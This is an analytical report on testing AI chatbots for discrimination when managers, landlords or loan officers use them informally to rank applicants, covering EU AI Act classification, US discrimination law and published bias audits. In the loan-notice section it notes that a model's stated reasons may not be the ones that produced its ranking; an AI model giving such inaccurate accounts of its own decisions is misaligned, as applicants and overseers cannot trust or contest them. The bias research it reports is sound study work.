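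Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than the human-written ones, even though they didn't name the candidate's employers or university. The tests measured consistency and the effect of AI writing, so they don't show whether either platform treats groups such as men and women differently.

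Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for some functions, including initial screening, though Privacy International couldn't establish how much of the scoring depends on it. The same family of models may therefore be used for both the platform's score and the manager's shortlist. The testers could have pasted their CVs into ChatGPT directly, but they would have had to invent the manager's request and decide what counted as a result. Talenteria supplied a form for the job, a place to upload the CV and the score a recruiter would see. Its customers can also ask the company to explain the findings.

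### What one manager could notice

Suppose the manager did become suspicious and checked her own shortlists. Six of the twelve applicants are men and six are women, and this time she has asked for five names. The chatbot picks three men and two women. The selection rates are 50% and 33%, so the impact ratio is 0.67, well under four-fifths. One more woman on the list would raise the ratio to 1, so whether the shortlist appears discriminatory or perfectly equal depends on a single applicant.

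Her original request for four names is even less informative. Only three splits are possible, and a lottery would produce them with these frequencies:

| Split between the sexes | Impact ratio | Share of lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 45.5% |
| 3 and 1 | 0.33 | 48.5% |
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

Drawing names from a hat, which is fair by construction, would break the four-fifths rule more than half the time.

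More applicants would help, but she would need a great many to find a small gap. Say the chatbot selects 30% of men and 28% of women with equally good CVs. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The number of applicants needed in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.72) ÷ (0.30 − 0.28)²

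or about 8,100. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risks, the middle bracket measures how much selections vary by chance, and the last is the gap squared. Halving the gap would therefore roughly quadruple the number. At six men and six women per vacancy, the manager would need about 1,350 vacancies. If the firm filled one a month, that would take more than 110 years.

If a million women applied for jobs through chats like hers, the gap would mean 20,000 fewer of them getting through than if the chatbot treated them like men. No manager, landlord or loan officer could notice this from their own decisions. The impact ratio would be 0.93, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would find nothing wrong, even with perfect data.

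Checking one decision at a time avoids the need for thousands of applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that changes the details revealing a person's sex, race or age, scores the person again and checks whether the decision flips. In a trial on US census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked as most suspicious found 55% of the people harmed. But the method needs repeated access to the same scorer and its cut-off score. The manager's chat has no cut-off, and a CV's place on the list depends on the other eleven. If she changed the name on CV 9 and got a new answer, the name might be the reason, or the chatbot's answers might vary even when the CV stays the same, as the recruitment platforms' answers did.

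### Testing without a declared use

Developers can test for a use before anyone declares it, and they already do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes tests of whether the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic imagined a person who might misuse the model, decided how much help would be too much, and built the tests around that.

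OpenAI likewise has a threshold for finding and exploiting unknown security flaws, and reports that GPT-6 Astra reached it. It also builds safety tests from difficult conversations people have had with its models. If developers can anticipate uses in weapons and hacking, they could also anticipate a manager asking a model about twelve CVs. On this view, the tests are missing because of what developers choose to test.

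The fairness tests that developers publish support this view. Anthropic's September card has three kinds of test under bias and integrity:

| Test | What the model does | Result for Mythos 5.1 without added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | Responds to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides | 98.3% even-handed |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | Answers questions that invite a stereotype | 100% correct when the answer is unknowable; 89.9% when the text gives it |
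| Election integrity | Handles harmful and harmless requests about elections | 99.67% harmless responses to harmful single requests; no refusals of harmless ones |

The question-answering benchmark comes closest to hiring, since it covers traits such as age, race, gender and disability. One question describes two organisers of a book club, aged 78 and 22, and asks which was forgetful. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. This is a reasonable test of whether a model jumps to conclusions about old people, but it doesn't require the model to select anyone. A model could answer correctly and still rank a 60-year-old's CV fifth when a manager wants a shortlist of four.

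None of the three has the model choose among applicants for a job, a flat or a loan. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the lens through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias, which may explain the emphasis.

The first nine sections of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card cover subjects such as harmful requests, health, hallucinations and alignment, but have no heading on bias or fairness. A test of decisions about people could still appear under another heading, and either company may run tests it doesn't publish. Google's cards may differ from both.

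Developers could find test scenarios without a declared use. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, observe that Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act both concentrate on specified applications. They started instead from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. They had GPT-5.4 turn its activities into situations with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or politics, and chose an option for each person. They found 506 cases in which choices differed significantly between groups.

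In these cases the model chose on behalf of the invented people, whereas the manager's chatbot judges applicants. The researchers also rewrote and retested scenarios that showed no difference, up to three times, so the 506 cases don't measure how often bias occurs. The cases do show that a developer can get a broad set of test situations from an ordinary survey, without waiting for anyone to report a use.

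The argument from dangerous abilities is largely right, because a developer can supply the trigger, knows the model version, and can invent the applicants a test needs. That means 8,100 per group, or far fewer if the test compares CVs that differ only in the name.

Fairness tests are harder to design than weapons tests in one respect. A single set of correct instructions shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, but an unfair gap appears only as a difference in rates over many decisions. The size of the gap may also depend on the jobs, the applicants and the wording of the request, so the developer has to guess which test cases resemble managers' real requests. The developer also has to choose a pass mark. The four-fifths rule would be a poor choice for a model with millions of users, because it would allow the gap that denies 20,000 women an interview.

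## Whom the law expects to test when nobody declared the use

Developers can test a model on hiring or lending decisions before anyone declares such a use, but the law seldom clearly requires it. In the EU, whether a developer must test depends mostly on how it describes its product. In the US, discrimination law holds the employer, landlord or lender responsible for the decision and mostly lets them choose whether to test the tool.

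### The EU's chain of definitions

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest testing duties for high-risk systems. Outside regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and consumer credit. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must check the system's data for bias and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

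Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documents.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. A manager using a writing assistant to rank twelve CVs is a fair example. Foreseeable misuse doesn't put a system on the high-risk list, but it matters for systems already on it. The maker of a CV-screening product, for example, has to consider that a customer might use it to choose people for redundancy. The maker of the writing assistant has no such duty, even if the manager's behaviour is predictable.

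Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A recruitment agency that builds an applicant-ranking tool on a general chatbot therefore has to test the tool.

### When "any task" includes hiring

The developer of an ordinary chatbot neither offers it for hiring nor clearly rules that out. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, covers this case. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The draft applies this particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

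Under the draft, excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough to keep it out of a product's intended purpose if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively promote that use. A developer whose terms exclude hiring may be safe if its marketing never touches on hiring and all its materials describe the limit clearly and coherently, but not if its tutorials rank candidates. Microsoft's exercise in ranking four animators with Copilot looks like the kind of example the Commission has in mind, so on this reading ranking candidates is probably part of Copilot's intended purpose.

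Paragraph 12 is in tension with paragraphs 10 and 77. Paragraph 10 repeats Article 3(12)'s definition of intended purpose and adds that foreseeable misuse, by definition, falls outside it. Yet paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as part of the intended purpose. In paragraph 77, the European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose the provider defines. A system whose purpose doesn't include a listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk".

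The paragraphs can be reconciled if paragraph 12 is a rule for reading what the provider has written. A manufacturer that sells glue "for all materials" has specified wood without mentioning it. Similarly, a developer that offers help with any task at work has specified hiring. Foreseeability then only helps settle what the broad description covers. This reading works less well for a developer that describes its product vaguely and promises nothing. Treating its silence as an intention goes further than Article 3(12), which refers to uses the provider has "specified".

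A footnote on software for comparing tenders also points towards a narrower reading. Such software isn't high-risk "just because" it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. So being able to rank people isn't enough by itself to make software high-risk, and a chatbot's developer could argue that its product shares only that ability with a hiring tool.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. They would still matter in practice, because national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

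### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, answered the Commission in July. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. BSA wants the guidelines to take account of limits set in contracts and usage policies, and to give examples of limits that suffice. It says a system clearly presented as not designed for particular high-risk uses should not be classified as high-risk.

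BSA would put the duty on the user instead. It regards any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a downstream party as a change of intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c), which would make that party the provider. It argues that developers may not be able to see or effectively control what customers do with such a system.

The claim about eliminating the category is overstated, since a developer can keep its system out of the high-risk class by describing consistent limits on its use. But those limits would have to cover every use on the high-risk list, from exam marking to asylum applications, and appear in every advert and tutorial that might suggest otherwise. A developer could reasonably ask whether a product with so many exclusions can still be sold as general-purpose.

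The argument about visibility is strong against a duty to supervise each customer but weaker against a duty to test before release. The European Commission points out in paragraph 78 that the provider must classify a system before putting it on the market, even if nobody is using it yet. At that stage the developer can use its own marketing to judge how the system might be used, and it can test the system on invented applicants. It also would not have to meet the high-risk standard for everything the model does. In its discussion of credit scoring, the Commission limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose, even if the system has others.

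The best argument for the Commission's reading is that the alternative gives the duty of testing to people who can't do it. A warehouse manager or a landlord with three flats can't examine a model's training data. The developer can, and it also profits from the broad description that attracted them. If one line of small print were enough to avoid that duty, every developer could sell a chatbot for all office work and leave the testing to its customers.

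But the Commission's rule gives developers a reason to exclude hiring everywhere instead of testing for it, because exclusion is much cheaper. If a developer does this, managers may keep using the model for hiring, and that use would then count as foreseeable misuse of a system that isn't high-risk.

| How the developer presents the chatbot | Who tests for hiring under the Commission's draft | Who tests under BSA's approach |
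|---|---|---|
| For any task, with no limits | The developer | Whoever uses it for hiring |
| Terms exclude hiring, but tutorials show how to rank candidates | The developer | Whoever uses it for hiring |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring | Not the developer; perhaps whoever uses it for hiring | Whoever uses it for hiring |

### An employee acting secretly

In the first two rows, the Commission's draft works well for the warehouse manager's secret shortlist, because the developer has to test the model before release whether or not anyone tells it about a dispatch vacancy. As the deployer of a high-risk system, her firm would also have duties such as human oversight and informing applicants. It couldn't carry these out without knowing about the chat, but the developer would still have tested the model.

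The third row is much harder, as is BSA's approach in all three rows. Someone at the firm would have to become the provider, and it isn't clear that typing a request is enough. The intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its materials, and the manager hasn't changed them. BSA's view that any high-risk use modifies the purpose is convenient for developers, but "modifying the purpose" in Article 25 could require something more deliberate, such as setting up a tool for recruiters.

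If her request did count, the new provider might be the manager or her employer. The Act defines a deployer as someone using a system "under its authority", and the firm never authorised this. But she was filling the firm's vacancy during her working day, so it would be odd to treat the shortlist as her private affair. Article 25 also covers any "other third-party", so it could apply to her personally. As the provider, she would need technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in an EU database before asking for the best four, and nobody would do this for twelve CVs.

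The loan officer's case is a little easier, because the bank licensed the assistant and uses it under its own authority, even though that use is for letters. The landlord has no employer, so any duty would fall on him.

The new provider might not get any help from the original one. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The same exclusion can therefore exempt a developer both from the high-risk rules and from helping the new provider that must follow them.

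The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could settle whether an improvised prompt changes a system's purpose. They don't appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Which requests count as high-risk

The draft interprets the employment entries on the list broadly. It reads them as covering any system that appreciably influences who gets the job, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if a person makes the final choice. One example is a tool that ranks the "top 5 candidates" for recruiters who remain free to overrule it.

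Some listed systems can escape through an exemption for those that don't materially influence the outcome, such as systems that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Applied to the requests a manager might make, the draft gives roughly these results:

| Task | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Organise CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Summarise each CV | Unclear |
| Score or rank applicants | High-risk |
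| Write a job description from requirements a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Work out the requirements as well | High-risk |
| Polish a promotion report the manager has finished | Exempt |
| Recommend whom to promote or dismiss | High-risk |

Summaries are hard to classify. The European Commission would leave out tools that merely present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, but include those that assess suitability. A tool whose summary ends with "a strong match for this role" would therefore be included. The two accurate summaries of CV 9 are harder to place, because each contains only facts, but the choice of facts probably decides who gets an interview. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. The warehouse manager, by contrast,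 reads only the summaries. BSA wants summarising excluded altogether.

A system also can't be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they would do a job is profiling under almost any interpretation. In one example, a background-check tool that alerts recruiters to "unexplained employment gaps" can't be exempt because it profiles people. Such an alert could easily lead a recruiter to reject CV 9, whose applicant spent fourteen months caring for a parent.

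Paragraph 90 applies to agents. Under it, a component that does only a narrow task loses its exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Suppose an agent extracts the text from emailed CVs, files it and puts the promising applicants in a folder. Extraction and filing alone would be harmless, but the Commission would classify all three steps as one system. Labelling emails "job application" is ordinary sorting, but labelling them "strong" or "weak" is a value judgement. BSA objects to both points. It argues that judging components as part of the larger system, which paragraph 75 also requires, makes a component's developer answerable for the whole system. It also argues that checking applicants against a recruiter's experience requirements should count as a narrow task if a recruiter reviews the result.

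These exemptions suit products built for one job. A general-purpose chatbot can do every task in the table, so its developer would struggle to show that it is intended only for the harmless ones.

The credit entry covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, which can be a number, a ranking or a label. A loan officer who asks which of twelve applicants looks safest is asking for such an evaluation. The entry doesn't cover loans to companies, even when the owner's personal finances back the loan, and the draft also excludes loans for leisure and travel.

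### Private tenancy

The list doesn't include choosing a private tenant, and the European Commission describes it as exhaustive. Housing appears only indirectly. One entry covers public benefits, including social housing. The credit entry applies to private landlords when a system produces a credit score that determines access to housing.

So the landlord's wording may matter a lot. If he gives the chatbot twelve people's incomes and asks who can be relied on to pay the rent, he is asking about creditworthiness, which the draft defines as the ability and willingness to meet a payment obligation. If he asks who would be quietest or look after the flat best, no entry seems to apply. A request for "the safest tenant" mixes the two kinds of question.

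A developer that wanted to test only what the Act requires could therefore test predictions about rent and ignore those about noise or damage, though either kind could keep someone from getting a home. EU equality law still prohibits racial discrimination in housing offered to the public, whatever tool the landlord uses, but it doesn't require anyone to test a chatbot.

### Nothing applies until December 2027

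None of the Annex III duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. By October only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

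The final classification guidelines don't seem to have appeared either. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026. The Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain deployers, including lenders that use AI to assess people's credit, must carry out before using a high-risk system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that feedback is open until 15 January 2027. A bank would struggle to complete the template for a model that a loan officer uses privately.

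The high-risk rules might not apply to systems already on the market for longer still. The draft applies them to systems released before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly, and BSA wants the cut-off moved to December 2027. This may not matter much for chatbots, because developers often replace the underlying models, but it is debatable whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

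Two other sets of EU rules already apply to general-purpose AI, and neither clearly requires a hiring test. The first is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models and names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether a model poses other large-scale risks, including to fundamental rights. A developer could decide that discrimination in hiring is one of them, but the code doesn't require it to.

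The second is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission designated ChatGPT in 2026. Providers of the largest designated services must assess their services' systemic risks every year, including foreseeable negative effects on the right to non-discrimination, and undergo an independent audit. This comes closest to a current duty to test, because foreseeable effects count even if the company never intended the use. However, OpenAI could comply with a general assessment that includes no test on job applicants. ChatGPT's designation also doesn't protect people whose applications are assessed with Claude.

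### Liability in the United States

American discrimination law largely applies the same way whether or not anyone declared a tool's use. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers with at least 15 employees, the Fair Housing Act covers most landlords, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. If the warehouse were in Ohio, the firm would be as responsible for the manager's shortlist as if she had picked the four names herself.

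A rejected applicant can argue that the firm treated her differently because of her sex, or that a neutral practice excluded far more women than men. The second argument, called disparate impact, doesn't require intent to discriminate, so the owner's ignorance of the chatbot is no defence. The firm would have to show that the practice was job-related and necessary for the business. That would be difficult for "the best four", since nobody checked which criteria the chatbot used to choose them.

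This gives employers a reason to test tools they know about, but a weak one where the use is secret. The applicant normally has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, and she has only a standard rejection email. Twelve applicants are also far too few to show a pattern. If she sues anyway, her lawyers might obtain the chat, provided the manager hasn't deleted it.

Federal agencies have become less likely to bring disparate-impact cases for applicants. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules. The order doesn't prevent private lawsuits under Title VII, which itself covers disparate impact.

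Much of this may not apply to small landlords. The Fair Housing Act exempts most rentals in a building with no more than four homes if the owner lives in one of them, although a separate federal law still bars the owner from discriminating by race.

#### Credit denial notices

Lenders have an extra duty that could expose a chatbot's part in a decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, and citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

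Suppose a loan officer asks an AI office assistant for the five safest of twelve applicants and refuses the rest. The bank's refusal notice lists reasons such as insufficient income, and for each applicant she ticks one that looks plausible. If the assistant ranked one of them low for moving house often, that applicant's notice is wrong, and neither she nor the bank knows it. Asking the assistant for its reasons wouldn't reliably fix this, since the reasons it gives might not be the ones that produced the ranking.

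The notice rule therefore makes it legally risky for a bank to use an untested chatbot, but it does not require a test for bias. The rule has no full equivalent in hiring or tenancy. An employer or landlord who rejects someone because of a credit or background report must tell them so and name the company that supplied the report, but a chatbot's assessment of a CV does not normally count as such a report.

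#### SafeRent and the makers of tools

The SafeRent case shows what changes when a named product screens tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would have covered much of the rent. The landlord turned her down after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She and others sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history, ignored the value of vouchers and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

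SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but the judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed and approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, to stop showing its score in certain cases where applicants use vouchers, and to have an outside organisation validate any new score for those applicants. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't bind other courts, but no statute had required the testing SafeRent promised. The case could begin because Louis had learned that a screening service was involved.

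A chatbot's developer would have a better defence than SafeRent, which sold landlords a score for choosing tenants. In a similar case about hiring, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants, could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. The judge contrasted Workday's software with simpler tools such as spreadsheets, and a general chatbot that ranks twelve people does more than a spreadsheet. But the warehouse manager's employer delegated nothing to the chatbot's developer and doesn't know the chatbot is being used, so it would be hard to show that the developer was the employer's agent.

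### Colorado and California

Of American laws, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to imposing a general duty to assess such tools. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026. They took it up again in 2026, so the 2024 text may no longer be the law in force.

That text classed a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as employment, housing or lending. It exempted chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they became a substantial factor in such a decision. The manager's shortlist would therefore have made an exempt chatbot high-risk, even if its marketing had not changed.

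The deployer then had to carry out an impact assessment, so her firm would have had to assess a tool it had never heard of. Developers had to take reasonable care against discrimination arising from "intended and contracted uses", so they could argue that a secret shortlist was neither intended nor contracted. Colorado's law thus covered more undeclared uses than the EU's definition does, but it left much of the work to deployers, who were the least likely to know about those uses.

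One of California's two sets of rules, its employment regulations, has been in force since October 2025 and covers any computer process that makes employment decisions or helps people make them. The regulations exclude ordinary software such as word processors and spreadsheets, unless it makes the decision, but have no separate exemption for general chatbots. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations don't require bias testing, but a court may consider whether an employer tested and how well, so a firm that never knew about the chatbot would have no tests to show the court.

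From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations add notices, opt-outs and a right to an explanation. They cover significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They apply mainly to businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million or with data on very large numbers of people. A sixty-person warehouse firm might well fall below both thresholds, and the man with three flats certainly would.

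## How to test a model for decisions it was never assigned

A developer can learn how its model would treat the warehouse manager's applicants by running a decision audit. In a decision audit, testers have the model make many decisions about invented people and compare the outcomes between groups. The testers write both the requests and the CVs, so nobody has to declare a use for the model first.

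### Seventy invented decisions

Anthropic published an early decision audit, DiscrimEval, in December 2023. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) wanted to anticipate the risks of applications that nobody had built. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, they had a language model suggest decisions that people might one day give to such a model. They started with 96 topics and ended with 70 scenarios, including a rental application and a place in public housing.

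Each scenario describes a person in a few sentences and ends with a yes-or-no question, such as whether to accept the person as a tenant. The description has blanks for age, gender and race. Nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups make 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 in all. A second set uses names to hint at race and gender instead of stating them.

A language model computes a probability for each word it could write next, so the testers could measure how likely "yes" was compared with "no" rather than just count the answers. They converted that probability, p, into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and compared each person's log-odds with those of a 60-year-old white man.

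Suppose the model gives that man an 80% chance of a "yes" for a flat and a woman with the same details 75%. The odds are 4 to 1 for him and 3 to 1 for her, so the gap in log-odds is ln 4 − ln 3, or 1.386 − 1.099, which is about 0.29. Log-odds give more weight to gaps near certainty. A fall from 99% to 94% is also five percentage points, but it makes a refusal six times as likely, and the gap in log-odds is about 1.84.

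A landlord who asked the model once about each of the two applicants would probably get "yes" both times and notice nothing. A tester who reads the model's probabilities can see the gap between the applicants without sending thousands of requests.

In the test, Claude 2 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than for the 60-year-old white man. It was less likely to do so for older people. The gaps were smaller when names replaced the stated race and gender.

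Tamkin and colleagues then tried adding sentences to the prompt. The most effective ones told the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it should decide as if it didn't know the person's age, race or gender. These removed much of the gap and otherwise changed the answers little.

"Yes" was supposed to be the good outcome for the person in all 70 scenarios, but human raters saw only 29 of them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes five of the 70. One asks whether to suspend someone's account permanently, so a model that answered "yes" more often for older people would have appeared to favor them. Five bad scenarios out of 70 probably don't change the overall result, but a developer that relied on a single scenario for tenancy would need to be sure that scenario was sound.

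A developer can forbid a use and still measure what happens when somebody ignores the rule. Anthropic did this in 2023, and says on its page about the study that it does not "endorse or permit" automated decisions in the high-risk uses it tested. The bias section of its September 2026 system card reports no such test.

### Paired CVs

DiscrimEval describes each person in only a few sentences, but the manager pastes in whole CVs. Economists have a method that suits whole CVs. They send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and count how many of each kind get a reply. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed the same method for language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They tried it on applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district and found moderate differences by race and gender.

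Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models in June. They borrowed their design from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one candidate had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a first phone interview.

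GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. The candidate with the White name got the "yes" in 953 of these, and the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave White names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points.

It isn't clear whether GPT-3.5 is more biased than human employers. Gao and colleagues compare its gap with a gap of 1.6 points among applications to the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points from the same field experiment, which would make GPT-3.5 about as biased as the companies.

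None of the thirteen later models favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those results are too weak to survive a correction for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs per model, for thirteen of the models. GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten models favoured women and two showed no clear gap. Here are six models with both results, in percentage points:

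| Model | Advantage of White over Black names | Advantage of men over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Claude 3 Haiku would have passed a test on race alone, yet it had the largest gender gap of all.

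Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias went too far at first and later improved. The results fit that explanation, but only one model represents the older generation, and they didn't examine how any of the models were trained. The newest of the fourteen models came out in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is still a concern, because US employment law also protects white people and men.

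An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on about 361,000 CVs. They drew each CV's experience, education and skills at random instead of using pairs, so that differences in quality between the groups would average out. The model scored each CV from 0 to 100 for one of 20 entry-level jobs.

Women scored about 0.45 points higher than otherwise similar men, and Black men 0.30 points lower than white men. These small differences matter near a cut-off. If applicants needed at least 80 points to get through, about 35% of them would. Compared with white men's chances, Black women's would be 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's 1.4 percentage points higher and Black men's 1.4 percentage points lower. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, covers five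 models. All five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The CVs also differed, so the wording of the question may not fully explain the difference. A developer who saw only one of these audits would have been confident about which sex the model favours.

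Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, adding names, pronouns and other details to suggest two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model gave the men's versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 3%, while the jobs suggested for men leaned only slightly more towards management. Part of the salary gap came from the testers' wording, such as describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", which an employer might see as real differences between candidates. But with the descriptions held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that acted as an ordinary recruiter. A manager who asks whom to interview and what to offer could therefore get answers that favour women on the first question and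 men on the second.

### Loans

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on mortgages. They took 1,000 real US applications and made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo then decided whether to approve the loan and chose an interest rate.

The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical finances, and set their interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with a below-average credit score of 654. On a typical loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. Stating an applicant's race is unrealistic because lenders are not allowed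 to use it, but gaps also appeared when only a name or city suggested it.

Bowen and colleagues chose mortgages because the rules on them are so strict, and didn't expect banks to use an off-the-shelf model for underwriting. A loan officer who secretly asks a chatbot to assess applicants would be using one that way.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed recent audit. It uses 8,373 real loan applications from five states, all of which lenders had turned down. The applicants came from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The testers made a second version of each application with the same income, debts and loan, but moved it to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models decided on both versions.

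Three of the four refused the original version clearly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The testers also tried adding instructions against bias. These are the average gaps in refusals, in percentage points:

| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told it is a fair-lending examiner |
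|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

Bowen and colleagues had more success with a plain instruction to "use no bias", which eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates by 60%. Developers evidently can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

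An audit that only counts approvals can miss unfairness in the reasons a model gives for refusals. Mistral-7B looks almost fair in the table, but when it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the copies. US lenders have to give specific reasons for a refusal, and an applicant can't correct or dispute "other". Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave credit history as a reason more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about credit history.

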